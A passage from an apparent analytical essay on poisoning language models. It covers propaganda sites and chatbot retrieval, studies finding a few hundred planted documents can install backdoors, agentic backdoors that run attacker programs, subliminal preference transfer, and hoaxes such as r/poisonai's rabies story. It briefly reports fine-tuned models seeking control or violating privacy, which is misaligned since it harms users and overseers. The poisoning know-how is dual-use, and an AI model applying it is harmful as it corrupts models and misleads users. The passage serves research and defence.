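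That last step is doubtful. Planted pages should also have their effect first in data voids, so both explanations predict much the same pattern. A contaminator can also create a void by inventing a story that no reliable outlet has any reason to cover. Lawfare describes disinformation as exploiting data voids, and Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, suggests that hostile states may be targeting them. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could do this but doubt that Pravda does, because it copies pro-Kremlin material of every kind without concentrating on neglected subjects. That is a reasonable argument about the network's strategy, but copying so widely will fill some voids even if the network isn't aiming at them.

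The more important difficulty is that a link is evidence of what a chatbot retrieved, and all four of these chatbots could search the web. When Copilot cited a Pravda page, it had most likely just found the page in a search, and its weights might contain nothing from the network. The 34 citations therefore provide almost no evidence for or against grooming through training data. The same is true of the 56 answers in which NewsGuard found links to Pravda stories, and NewsGuard writes of the network infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data". Demos pays particular attention to people placing false material on credible-looking sites so that chatbots will find it when they search. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) and Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) also concern what chatbots fetch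 and cite. FDD (2026), an American think tank, confined its study of foreign influence to citations because it considered poisoned training data too hard to measure.

The rates at which chatbots repeat false claims are harder to classify, because an answer without a link could come from training data or a web search. In NewsGuard's test, about 151 answers repeated a false claim, and at least 95 of those contained no link to a Pravda story. Some came from the two chatbots that never cite sources. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim but never cited Pravda. It may have learned the claims in training, found them on other sites, or guessed wrong on a yes-or-no question. Greene and Shapiro found a similar mismatch between models, in which Gemini cited no Kremlin sites and ChatGPT rarely sided with the Kremlin. They also measured answers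 without identifying what produced them.

To test whether a model learned Pravda's claims in training, researchers would have to switch off search, use a model whose training data extends well into 2025, and ask about claims that appeared only on Pravda's sites. The claims about the Armenian laboratories would be a good choice. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so there is still no direct evidence that any model has learned anything from the network.

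Developers have begun to act on the retrieval figures anyway. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the report on a multilingual model, describes removing Pravda's sites and other EU-sanctioned domains from the training data, which its developers believe nobody had done before. It cites NewsGuard's one-third figure as part of the reason. Excluding the network is an easy and probably wise precaution, but that figure came from chatbots' answers, so it cannot show how much of the network any model had trained on.

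## How much planted text does it take to change a model?

Even a successful campaign contributes only a tiny share of a large model's training text. If the effect of planted text depends on that share, larger training sets protect developers by diluting the planted text. If the effect depends on the number of planted documents instead, a few hundred could affect a large model as much as a small one.

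### Share and number

Researchers used to measure planted text as a share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to plant text in pretraining data and then examine the finished chatbot. Its models ranged in size from 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts) and were trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were planted. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training. One made a model produce gibberish after a trigger, one made it repeat its private instructions, and one made it favour certain products and false facts without a trigger. The fourth, meant to make a model answer dangerous requests, did not last through post-training. The gibberish attack worked even when only 0.001% of the tokens were planted.

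A 0.1% share of a modern training collection would be billions of tokens, which few contaminators could plant. But these models all trained on the same amount of text, so a larger share always meant more planted documents.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which Souly, Rando and colleagues published in October 2025, separated the two. The team trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about twenty tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The largest model saw 260 billion tokens, more than twenty times as many as the smallest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through each model's training text. It also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of clean text, and it ran each of the 24 combinations three times, making 72 models.

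The planted documents linked a trigger phrase to random text. The team tested whether a model had learned the link by having it continue 300 ordinary excerpts with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the results, a measure that is low for fluent text and high for gibberish. An increase of 50 already meant visibly damaged text. With 250 planted documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. If the attack had depended on that share, the largest model should have needed more than 5,000 documents.

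According to Anthropic, which took part in the study, the two largest models began to produce gibberish after seeing roughly 100 to 125 planted documents, and the smallest after about 150 to 250. The larger models seem, if anything, to have needed fewer examples to learn the backdoor.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They varied the share of planted samples from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many planted samples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. According to the formula they fitted to those results, using 100 times as much training data raises the number of planted samples needed for 80% success only from about 30 to about 34.

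A likely reason is that the trigger appears only in the planted documents. Each one slightly strengthens the connection between the trigger and the gibberish, and training on billions of tokens of clean text does little to weaken it. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution. Nightshade's altered pictures of dogs, by contrast, had to outweigh real pictures of dogs, and the number needed rose with the amount of clean data. The number of planted examples may matter most when little other material covers the same subject, though that is an inference from two very different experiments.

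### What the figure of 250 covers

Many accounts of this result overstate it. Nolan's Fortune article, *A small amount of bad data can ‘poison’ even the largest AI* (2025), says the planted files had affected "the largest models on the market". TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* says such files can disrupt models "regardless of their size". Even Davies and Gal, who co-wrote the study, use the phrase "regardless of model size" in their summary, and the defence of data poisoning in The Conversation relies on the same idea.

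The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Reflection's Beam trained on about ninety times as many tokens as that model, so 250 documents would make up about one in 57 million of its tokens. The pattern held as the training text grew about fortyfold, and it may well continue, but nobody is publicly known to have tested it at Beam's scale.

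There is little reason to expect larger models to be harder to poison. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites earlier work in which a model with 72 billion parameters learned backdoors much more easily than one with 1.5 billion. But that work used fine-tuning, where planted examples make up a far larger share of the data than they would in pretraining.

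The 250 documents made models produce gibberish, which is about the easiest behaviour to plant, so it is also an exaggeration to say that 250 documents can corrupt a model in any way a contaminator likes. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code or ignoring safeguards, and that earlier work found these harder to produce.

False beliefs also seem harder to plant. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on forty false facts. Its belief rate was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with a hundred and only 32% with five hundred. The model did not believe most of the false facts even when researchers chose the training documents themselves and used hundreds per fact.

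*Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that models could come to believe false documents even when the training data contained clear signs that they were false. The signs weakened belief only in the most egregious claims.

### Shifting a preference

Graf and colleagues tested something closer to what Tolvane wants. They wrote short exchanges that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair of names, they planted forty exchanges in the pretraining text and kept twenty for testing. They scored each model by how often it preferred the favoured answer to the version with the names swapped, so a model with no preference would score about 50%.

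Their largest model had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 52 billion tokens. Without planted text, it scored 52.5%. The table shows how far planted text moved this score, and how much of the shift remained after post-training on clean data. The comment counts are based on about fifty tokens per comment.

| Planted share of tokens | Planted tokens | Equivalent in short comments | Shift before post-training | Shift after post-training |
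|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 52 million | about 1 million | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |
| 0.01% | 5.2 million | about 100,000 | 18.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 0.001% | 520,000 | about 10,000 | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |

The smallest dose had more than half the effect of one a hundred times larger, at least before post-training. It was also close in size to the gibberish experiment's 420,000 tokens (250 documents of about 1,680 tokens each). But that much text amounts to thousands of separate comments, and the dose produced only a moderate tilt between two brands.

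The difference in length also makes it harder to estimate how much work a contaminator would have to do. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, getting 250 surviving pages takes roughly 190,000 attempts. But 250 comments of fifty tokens contain only 12,500 tokens, about 3% of the text that installed the backdoor, and nobody has shown that so little would work. Getting 10,000 surviving comments would take about 8 million attempts on random pages. If Tolvane posted only on pages that allow comments, it would still need about 260,000 comments that stayed up.

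Whether ten thousand comments could shift a commercial model depends on whether the share of planted text or its amount matters more. Tolvane would need nearly five million comments to reach 0.001% of Beam's training text. The results from Graf and colleagues' smaller models suggest that the amount matters more. A model with 65 million parameters was trained on 260,000 planted tokens, 0.01% of its training text, and shifted by 9.5 points. One with 709 million parameters was trained on 284,000, only 0.001% of its training text, and shifted by 11.1 points. With ten times as much planted text, the two models shifted by 18.6 and 17.6 points. The comparison is rough, since the larger model may learn more from each example, and both models are tiny by commercial standards.

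DFRLab predicts that the Pravda network will almost certainly skew future models. The experiments make an effect plausible, but not almost certain. Even at 300 tokens a page, the network's 40,000 archived English-language pages would hold 12 million tokens before filtering, far more than the smallest dose in the table. But the network spreads its text over thousands of stories, so each false claim gets much less. Its pages also compete with an enormous amount of honest reporting on the war in Ukraine, whereas the comparisons between Citroën and Renault had hardly any competition. A general pro-Kremlin slant might still build up across many stories.

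### What survives post-training

The last column of the table matters more to a chatbot's users than the one before it, because the public rarely uses a model straight from pretraining. Graf and colleagues found that post-training removed a larger share of the planted preference from larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift at the highest dose, and the two largest kept less than 15%. The shift that remained in the 1.3-billion-parameter model may be partly noise, because the highest dose left a smaller shift than a dose one-tenth the size. When the team planted the exchanges as plain prose, without labels for the question and answer, that model ended up 0.3 points less favourable to the promoted brand than a clean one.

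Zhang and colleagues found a more lasting effect with the same 0.1% share of planted text. Their models, some several times larger, consistently favoured the planted products and false facts after post-training. They tested a hundred comparisons rather than three, and used different post-training data. Either difference might explain the disagreement, but neither team tested which one does.

The evidence on backdoors is also mixed. Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, for at least 1,700 steps, with models that switched to German almost every time the trigger appeared. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that varied with how the team had mixed the planted samples into the earlier training. Post-training worked much better, and a short round of it on German questions with English answers nearly eliminated the backdoor. But this data taught almost the exact opposite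 of the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor may not have data so well suited to removing it. The team did not test whether the gibberish backdoor in its 72 models would survive realistic post-training.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. They planted text only in the pretraining data. If the backdoor worked, an agent that encountered the trigger would download and run a program the attacker had chosen.

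When 0.1% of the tokens were planted and the trigger could occur naturally in a user's request, the largest agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts. The middle-sized agent did so on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%. These rates hardly changed over the later stages of post-training, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

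The backdoor was much weaker when the trigger was a rare string of symbols that an attacker would have to get into the agent's input, working on 10.5% of prompts in the largest model. When the team planted only 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the tokens, the command still appeared on 1.4% of prompts. An agent that ran a stranger's program that often would be dangerous. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, again close to the amount in the gibberish experiment, but the behaviour was far less reliable. The 1.4% figure also comes from a single training run, and the command appeared slightly less often, on 0.8% of prompts, in a run with twenty times as much planted text.

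In this experiment larger models kept more of what they had learned from planted text, whereas Graf and colleagues found that they kept less. A possible explanation is that clean post-training rarely includes the trigger, so it has little effect on the backdoor, but it constantly adjusts how the model answers ordinary questions. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this. They also leave out midtraining. Vasilios Mavroudis, who co-wrote the gibberish study, told Nolan that preliminary evidence suggests further training on curated, clean data weakens planted behaviour.

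### Making a model worse at everything

The kind of sabotage that Poison Fountain attempts needs neither a trigger nor a message. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how a model's overall quality falls as the corrupted share of its training text grows. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the text was corrupted, and compared their perplexity on clean text, where a higher figure means worse predictions. If ε is the corrupted share and Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, their results approximately follow a power law:

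Δ ≈ C × ε^a

The constant C sets the overall size of the damage, and the exponent *a* determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the share of corrupted text falls. Cutting that share to a tenth reduces the damage to a tenth if *a* is 1, and to a hundredth if *a* is 2.

A simple argument gives an exponent of 2. Training moves a model's weights towards the point where its error is smallest. A little corrupted text shifts that point by a distance proportional to ε. Error is nearly flat around its minimum and rises only with the square of the distance, so the harm grows as ε² and a small shift does very little.

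Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers and that changed with the model's size and the stage of training. They suggest that the simple argument fails because much of what a model learns comes from rare, extreme examples. A training process that gives more weight to such examples also gives corrupted text more influence. In a simplified mathematical model of this trade-off, the exponent depends on how much data there is for each quantity to be learned. With one plausible mix of ordinary and extreme examples, it is 0.6 when data is limited and about 1.33 when data is plentiful. Cutting the corrupted text to a tenth would then reduce the damage to about a quarter with limited data, and to about a twentieth with plentiful data.

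The model is a form of linear regression, much simpler than a chatbot, so these exponents are not forecasts for chatbots. But in both the theory and the measurements, the damage shrinks as the corrupted share of the data shrinks. Dilution therefore does limit someone who wants to make a model worse in general, and a few hundred pages of faulty code among trillions of tokens are unlikely to have a noticeable effect.

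### Harmless-looking data

Fine-tuning data can also change a model without mentioning the subject of the change. In an experiment on "subliminal learning", researchers told a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned only on those numbers, then sometimes named cats as its favourite animal. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that preferences can also pass through faithful paraphrases of unrelated sentences. A preference for dolphins rose by about 19 points, and by almost as much when the sentences contradicted it.

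This effect is uneven and its cause is disputed. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in eight more kinds of task, but in summarising text, a preference for whales was almost always passed on and a preference for giraffes never was. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a model instead of all its weights. Most of the evidence also comes from cases in which the same model wrote the data and learned from it. If the effect is limited to such cases, it would be of little use to an outsider.

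Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, got around that restriction. They had one model write answers while favouring a particular person, country or religion, removed anything that referred to the favourite, and fine-tuned other models from several companies on the ordinary-looking answers that remained. In one test, the share of questions about favourites that drew the answer "Ronald Reagan" rose from zero to 96% in Qwen3-14B and 74% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 6% in Gemma 4 12B. In a separate test of thirty public figures on models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, the larger models tended to shift more.

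Here the effect depended on the share of planted examples in the training set rather than their number. Two thousand planted examples in a set of 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. This contradicts the gibberish result only if all planted behaviour works in the same way. Clean answers to ordinary questions may weaken a general pro-Reagan bias, since they train the model to answer such questions without it, but clean examples that don't contain a trigger do nothing to change the model's response to that trigger.

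Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also change behaviour well beyond it. In cases of "emergent misalignment", models trained to write insecure code have sought control or violated privacy in unrelated tasks. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about why this happens, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) suggests that some of the misalignment may be hard to distinguish from the effects of models forgetting their earlier training.

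Tolvane could not easily exploit these results by posting comments, because in these experiments the planted examples made up a large part of a small dataset that the developer chooses. Someone who publishes a fine-tuning dataset for others to download could do so much more easily.

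## Can satire, protest and manipulation be told apart?

Researchers who run poisoning experiments know why the planted text is there because they wrote it. On the web, readers have to infer an author's reasons from what a page says, where it appears and what the author does afterwards. This is especially hard when the author is joking with other people and trying to fool a machine at the same time, as members of the Reddit forum r/poisonai do.

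### How a joke about rabies reached a search engine

The forum opened in January 2026 and had about 45,000 members by June, according to *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* (Tom's Guide). It describes itself as a source of "Accurate, Verified and Trusted Information", and its members post made-up news, such as American regulators ruling that a vanilla soy latte is legally a three-bean soup. Their favourite story was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. Members mourned him in the replies and complained about chatbots that said he was alive.

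In June the story grew to include Donald Trump. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* quotes a post announcing that Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had supposedly told him that a bite from Vance would make him immortal. The post gave 2001 as Vance's year of birth and 205 as his age at death. A site called WKNA49, which looked like a local broadcaster's, then ran the story as news. By 25 June, the search engine DuckDuckGo was showing users short answers, written by its Search Assist feature, that said Trump was dead.

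The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited the WKNA49 page and an unrelated ABC News report about an Ohio man who had died of rabies. DuckDuckGo replied that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist. The company corrected the result and said it was planning updates.

The evidence suggests that the false answer came from web retrieval rather than training. DuckDuckGo says in its help pages that Search Assist scans the web, writes an answer from what it finds and links to one or two sources, and this answer had two links. It also appeared within three weeks of Trump's supposed death, too soon for a model to have learned the story in training. DuckDuckGo then fixed the result without waiting for a new model. Even so, the OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), another machine-written entry in its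 incident monitor, attributes the answer to poisoned training data. Nobody has shown that r/poisonai has changed any model's weights.

DuckDuckGo's description of the incident as a deliberate trick is only partly right. According to Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026), WKNA49 is a fake news site that seems to run largely on AI and took its story from r/poisonai. If so, the subreddit's members wrote the joke, but a third party turned it into the news report that Search Assist cited. Whoever runs the site may have only wanted visitors. The site was convincing enough that Tom's Guide called it an official news channel.

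The wording of the search probably helped as well. A widely shared screenshot shows the query "when did trump die of rabies", which assumes the death, as NewsGuard's question about Truth Social assumed the ban. Anyone who typed that had probably already heard the joke, so it is unclear whether the answer deceived anybody.

### One joke and three audiences

*Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (Gupta, Liu and Joshi, 2026) analyses satirical news using the literary critic Wayne Booth's idea of the unreliable narrator. The narrator of a satirical article reports something absurd in earnest, and the author expects readers to notice that the author means something different. For example, The Onion's reporter solemnly passes on advice to eat rocks, and the joke works because readers know the advice is absurd.

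The members of r/poisonai want people on the forum to see that the story is made up, and they leave plenty of clues, including the forum's name and a vice president who died at 205. They want AI systems to miss those clues. This also affects people who later ask a chatbot a question without having visited the forum or been told about the joke.

So the same post can be satire for one audience and manipulation for another, and it is a mistake to sort such posts into one category or the other. It is more useful to ask what the author wanted each audience to believe, and whether that audience had a fair chance of seeing through it. The Onion's article gave its readers that chance. Google's summary later denied it to other people by leaving out the clues that the article was satire, but The Onion played no part in that. Members of r/poisonai, by contrast, plan for such clues to be removed.

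This matters more to the third audience if the claim no longer looks absurd after a chatbot has summarised it. Search Assist kept the part about Kennedy, so most people would have seen that something was wrong. But the forum also made up a claim that the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI* had sold out until 2030. In a chatbot's polite summary, that would read like ordinary news about a shortage.

Members might answer that people ought to trust chatbots less, and that a silly falsehood is an easy way to teach them. That is a reasonable aim for a protest, but a person who receives a false answer and never finds out learns nothing from it. In this case, the journalists who reported the mistake taught the lesson to their readers, who were not necessarily the people who had seen the answer.

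### Motive, intention and recklessness

People arguing about whether such posts are innocent often confuse motive, intention, knowledge and recklessness. A motive is the reason someone acts, such as amusement, money or fear of AI. An intention is the result they are trying to achieve. Someone acts knowingly if they know that harm will almost certainly follow, even if they don't want it. Someone acts recklessly if they see a serious risk of harm and go ahead without a good enough reason. Courts have their own versions of these distinctions, but the everyday ones are enough to show where people disagree.

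Journalists have attributed different motives to r/poisonai. *Suchmaschinen-KI behauptet, Trump sei an Tollwut gestorben* (Schurter, 2026) describes targeted sabotage meant to draw attention to the problems of AI. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) attributes the incident partly to a coordinated attack by anti-AI activists and partly to AI combining sources badly. Many members may just enjoy the game. The group has 45,000 members, so each of these motives could apply to some of them.

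The group's intention is much clearer than its motives. A forum called "poisonai" exists to get false statements into AI systems, and members who post there almost certainly know that. A good motive doesn't change that intention. A peptide seller who believes in his product has a better motive than one who doesn't, but both intend readers to mistake them for satisfied patients.

People can intend to make a chatbot repeat a falsehood without intending to hurt anyone, and most of the forum's posts, such as one claiming that blue whales are orange, would hurt nobody. A president's death is a more serious subject. In April 2013, American share prices dropped for a few minutes after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. The rabies story was far less believable, and the people who wrote it could reasonably have expected no investor to act on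 it.

Posting an invented home remedy for animal bites on r/poisonai would be reckless, even if the post were funny and meant only to embarrass a technology company. Rabies is almost always fatal once symptoms appear, and a person who has been bitten needs a vaccine quickly. Whoever posted the remedy would know that the forum's users hope to get their posts into chatbots' answers and that frightened people ask chatbots about bites.

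Members also have little control over who is affected. Dellinger points out that DuckDuckGo had been attracting users as the AI-free alternative to Google, and earlier in June had released a browser extension advertised as the "No AI" way to search. A protest against AI therefore embarrassed one of the few search companies that were making AI easier to avoid. DuckDuckGo did offer AI answers, but it seems an odd company to target, and most likely nobody chose it deliberately.

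### The hot-dog hoax

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, persuaded chatbots that he excelled at eating hot dogs. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, published in February 2026, he says that the trick took him twenty minutes and that he wanted to expose a weakness other people were already using. Here too the chatbots evidently found the claim by searching the web, since he had only just published it.

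*Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Germain's account of how chatbots responded to his article. They sometimes noted that it might be a joke, so he added the words "this is not satire", and for a while they seemed to take it more seriously, although Anthropic's Claude was not fooled.

This was an informal trial by one reporter, who had no unedited copy of the page for comparison, and chatbots give different answers to the same question from one day to the next. But if the effect was real, the chatbots treated an author's description of his own page as evidence about the page. That is poor evidence, because a hoaxer can easily add a statement that he is not joking, and honest writers rarely need to.

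A person couldn't take the denial at face value either. Satirists often stay in character. The Onion calls itself "America's Finest News Source", and r/poisonai's claim to be accurate and verified is a similar joke. Readers understand these statements because they know who is making them, but a chatbot that judges a page mainly by its text doesn't.

Germain intended to deceive machines at least as clearly as the members of r/poisonai did. He differs from them mainly in what he did for the third audience. He chose a claim that could hardly harm anyone who believed it, then told the public that it was false and how he had done it. Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* calls the hoax an experiment, which seems fair. The Swedish researchers who invented a disease to test chatbots were also running an experiment, but theirs was riskier because a person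 with real symptoms might have come across the advice before the researchers explained themselves.

### Stories written for future models

Some people write text intended to improve the behavior of future models. They worry that a language model learns how an AI is supposed to behave partly from what people write about AI, and that it might come to imitate the machines that lie, rebel and kill in much of this writing. In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander awarded $5,000 to a project by Aaron Silverbook to generate about five thousand novels in which AI behaves well. Alexander wrote that they were still working out how to get the books into training data.

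Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the underlying idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by pretraining models of 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. Adding many documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned choices in their tests from 45% to 9%, and some of the difference remained after post-training. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, so the result doesn't show that a novelist could achieve the same thing from outside.

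Alexander and Silverbook mean well, but presumably some propagandists do too. Someone who wrote a story about an admirable AI that always defers to the government, or one that always talks women out of having abortions, would also think it taught good conduct. If good motives were enough to justify planting text in training data, anyone with firm convictions could do it without restraint.

The better defence of the novels is that they don't mislead anybody. A novel makes no false claim about the world, its human readers know that it is fiction, and its backers have announced what it is for. A developer who hears about the project can include the books or leave them out. Offering them to developers as a labelled collection would be more respectful still, because the people responsible for the model would decide whether to use them, and the backers would not have to hope that a crawler picks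 them up. If someone posted the novels under thousands of invented names so that developers could not recognise them, the motive would still be good, but the project would start to resemble the peptide campaign.

Being open with the developer does not fully resolve the concern about users, who may never learn that such stories shaped a model's character. But the same is true of everything else in the training data, and of the choices made by the developer's own staff.

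### Evidence of intent

An author's stated aim is usually the best evidence that they intended to influence machines, but it is less useful for showing that they intended harm. Ben Torres Ezrick's openness about the Ballot Brief, for example, revealed nothing sinister. Statements can also be ironic or false, and one member of a group cannot speak for the rest.

Coordination is evidence that several people share a purpose, but it doesn't show what that purpose is. Dozens of strangers repeating a joke can look like a campaign, as can dozens of newspapers printing the same agency report. Repetition has a similar weakness, because spammers, fans, activists and press offices all repeat themselves, and copying software can make one person's post look like the opinion of a hundred people.

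Text that a site serves only to crawlers, such as the hidden links of Poison Fountain, is meant for machines, but this doesn't prove that its author wanted to corrupt a model. Some sites give a plain version of a page to crawlers because crawlers don't run scripts. In 2025 the internet company Cloudflare introduced AI Labyrinth, a tool that leads crawlers that ignore a site's rules into a maze of machine-written pages. The aim was to waste the crawlers' time, not to change what a model learned, and Cloudflare said it used factual material so as not to spread misinformation. An investigator therefore still has to read hidden text to find out what its author wanted it to do.

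Where an author publishes something can show whom they expected to deceive, as the peptide sellers' choice of r/biohackers probably did. A page that fills a data void is weaker evidence of intent, because an honest enthusiast also has the most to add on a neglected subject.

A clear label, such as "satire" or "treated with Nightshade", is good evidence that the author did not want to deceive the people who read it. A missing label proves little, because jokes are usually worse with one. Labels can also get lost when another site copies a joke, as ResFrac did with The Onion's article.

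An author's later behavior can reveal more about intent than the text itself. Someone who learns that a chatbot has repeated their joke as medical advice and promptly posts a correction probably never wanted that result, while someone who celebrates and posts more of the same probably did. But a correction is weaker evidence once journalists have exposed the falsehood, because the author then has little to lose by making it, and an author who stays silent may not know what the chatbot said.

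The table applies this evidence to four cases.

| Evidence | r/poisonai | Germain's hoax | Pravda network | Peptide sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | In the forum's name, though members stay in character | Explained fully in his article | No public admission | No public admission |
| Coordination | Many members build on one story | None; he worked alone | Strong; software runs the sites together | Likely, from posting patterns that moderators saw |
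| Text only for crawlers | None reported | None reported | None reported, but few people visit | None reported |
| Placement | A forum for such jokes | A page he had written himself | Its own sites, which republish other outlets' material | A forum for ordinary users of the products |
| Repetition | Dozens of posts about Vance | One article | Millions of articles a year | Enough for moderators to ban the subject |
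| Labels | The forum's name is a clue | A false denial that it was satire | Sanctioned outlets' articles under other names | Sellers posing as members |
| Correction afterwards | None reported | He revealed the hoax himself | None reported | None reported |

Counting the rows would be misleading. Germain denied that his article was satire, which looks as bad as anything in the table, yet his case is the most innocent because he exposed the lie himself. He and r/poisonai were explicit about meaning to influence machines, and the doubt is about whether users could be harmed. In the peptide case, the intent to influence machines has to be inferred, but it would be wrong for sellers to pose as ordinary forum members whether they had chatbots in mind or only the forum's readers.

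Pravda has the least certain aim of the four, but it clearly disguises sanctioned outlets. Manipulation is generally easier to distinguish from satire and protest by evidence that the author hid something from people who would have wanted to know it than by evidence that the author had machines in mind.

### What satire classifiers have learned

Nobody could weigh all this evidence by hand for billions of pages, so a program that could tell satire from manipulation by reading the text would help. Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2026), in *WISE*, tested ten small language models on a similar task. They used 20,000 titles of Reddit posts, half labelled "satire" and half with labels that they counted as fake news. They trained each model on some of the titles and tested it on others it had not seen. The best model, MiniLM, classified 87.6% of titles correctly and the weakest 82.4%, compared with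 the 50% expected from guessing.

How impressive the figure is depends on what the labels mean. They come from *r/Fakeddit* (Nakamura, Levy and Wang, 2019), a larger collection of posts from 22 Reddit sources. Nakamura and colleagues gave every post from a forum the same label, based on the forum's theme, rather than judging each post individually. The satirical posts come from four forums, including one for The Onion and one for the Irish satirical site Waterford Whispers News.

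Half of the posts that Chhetri and colleagues counted as fake news come from the comments on r/photoshopbattles, a forum where members compete to alter a picture in amusing ways. Their titles are captions for the altered pictures, and the people who wrote them were playing a game whose rules everyone knew. Nakamura and colleagues had labelled these posts "manipulated content", which describes the pictures accurately but doesn't imply an intent to deceive.

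The other half comes from three forums whose posts are labelled "misleading content". One collects propaganda posters, many of them historical. Another is r/fakefacts, whose name makes clear that the facts are fake. The third, r/savedyouaclick, quotes clickbait headlines and then gives away the answer. Nakamura and colleagues removed the answers and kept the headlines. A person who posts a century-old cartoon about the Boer War because it is interesting, or who gives away the answer to a misleading headline to save readers a click, is not spreading fake news.

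Chhetri and colleagues describe both groups as "intentionally deceptive content" and therefore a fair stand-in for fake news, but that description seems wrong for most of these posts. The labels record which forum a post came from, not what its writer intended, and a model can score well by learning that Onion headlines sound like news and captions for altered pictures don't. Older work by Nakamura and colleagues shows signs of this. Their model, trained on pictures and titles together, misclassified 3.3% of the altered pictures but 32.8% of the satire.

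People also find these categories difficult. Two of the researchers behind *r/Fakeddit* separately sorted 150 posts into its six categories, and their agreement was 0.54, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Chhetri and colleagues mention a much smaller collection of 283 fake news articles and 203 satirical ones. People had checked each article in it, and earlier classifiers generally scored between the mid-seventies and the low eighties on it. The team attributes its own better result to more data and a more careful procedure, but easier categories could also explain it.

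Even with perfect labels, a program could not always identify a writer's intent from the text alone. One person might post "JD Vance has died of rabies" to amuse a friend, while another posts the same sentence in the hope that a chatbot will repeat it. Telling the two writers apart would require information about the forum, the account and what else the writer had done.

### When nearly every flag is wrong

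Even if the 87.6% accurately measured how well a program recognises manipulation, it would be a poor guide to the program's performance on the web, because Chhetri and colleagues tested on equal numbers of each kind of post and most web pages are not manipulative.

If one page in 1,000 is manipulative and the classifier is right 87.6% of the time on both manipulative and non-manipulative pages, it would flag about 88 of the 100 manipulative pages in a set of 100,000. It would also wrongly flag 12.4% of the other 99,900 pages, or about 12,388. Only about 88 of the roughly 12,476 flagged pages, or 0.7%, would therefore be manipulative.

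If *p* is the share of pages that are manipulative and *a* is the classifier's accuracy on both kinds, the share of flagged pages that really are manipulative is:

(p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a))

| Manipulative pages in the collection | Share of flagged pages that are manipulative |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 6.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 44% |
| 1 in 2 | 87.6% |

One in 1,000 is an assumption, and the true share may be lower. Even Pravda's English-language site supplied a far smaller share of Common Crawl's archive. If the share is one in 1,000, the classifier would have to leave about 99.9% of innocent pages unflagged for even half of its flags to be right.

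Whether this is acceptable depends on how the flags are used. A developer that only excludes flagged pages from training would lose about an eighth of its collection, less than ordinary quality filters remove, though the lost pages might include a good deal of harmless humour. Someone who used the flags to accuse authors of manipulation would be wrong more than 99 times in 100.

The lower rows of the table suggest that the classifier is most useful after evidence about coordination and placement has narrowed the search. For example, if moderators have already noticed a group of new accounts praising the same peptide, perhaps half of the posts are covert advertising, and a classifier this accurate could help sort them.

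### What larger models can do

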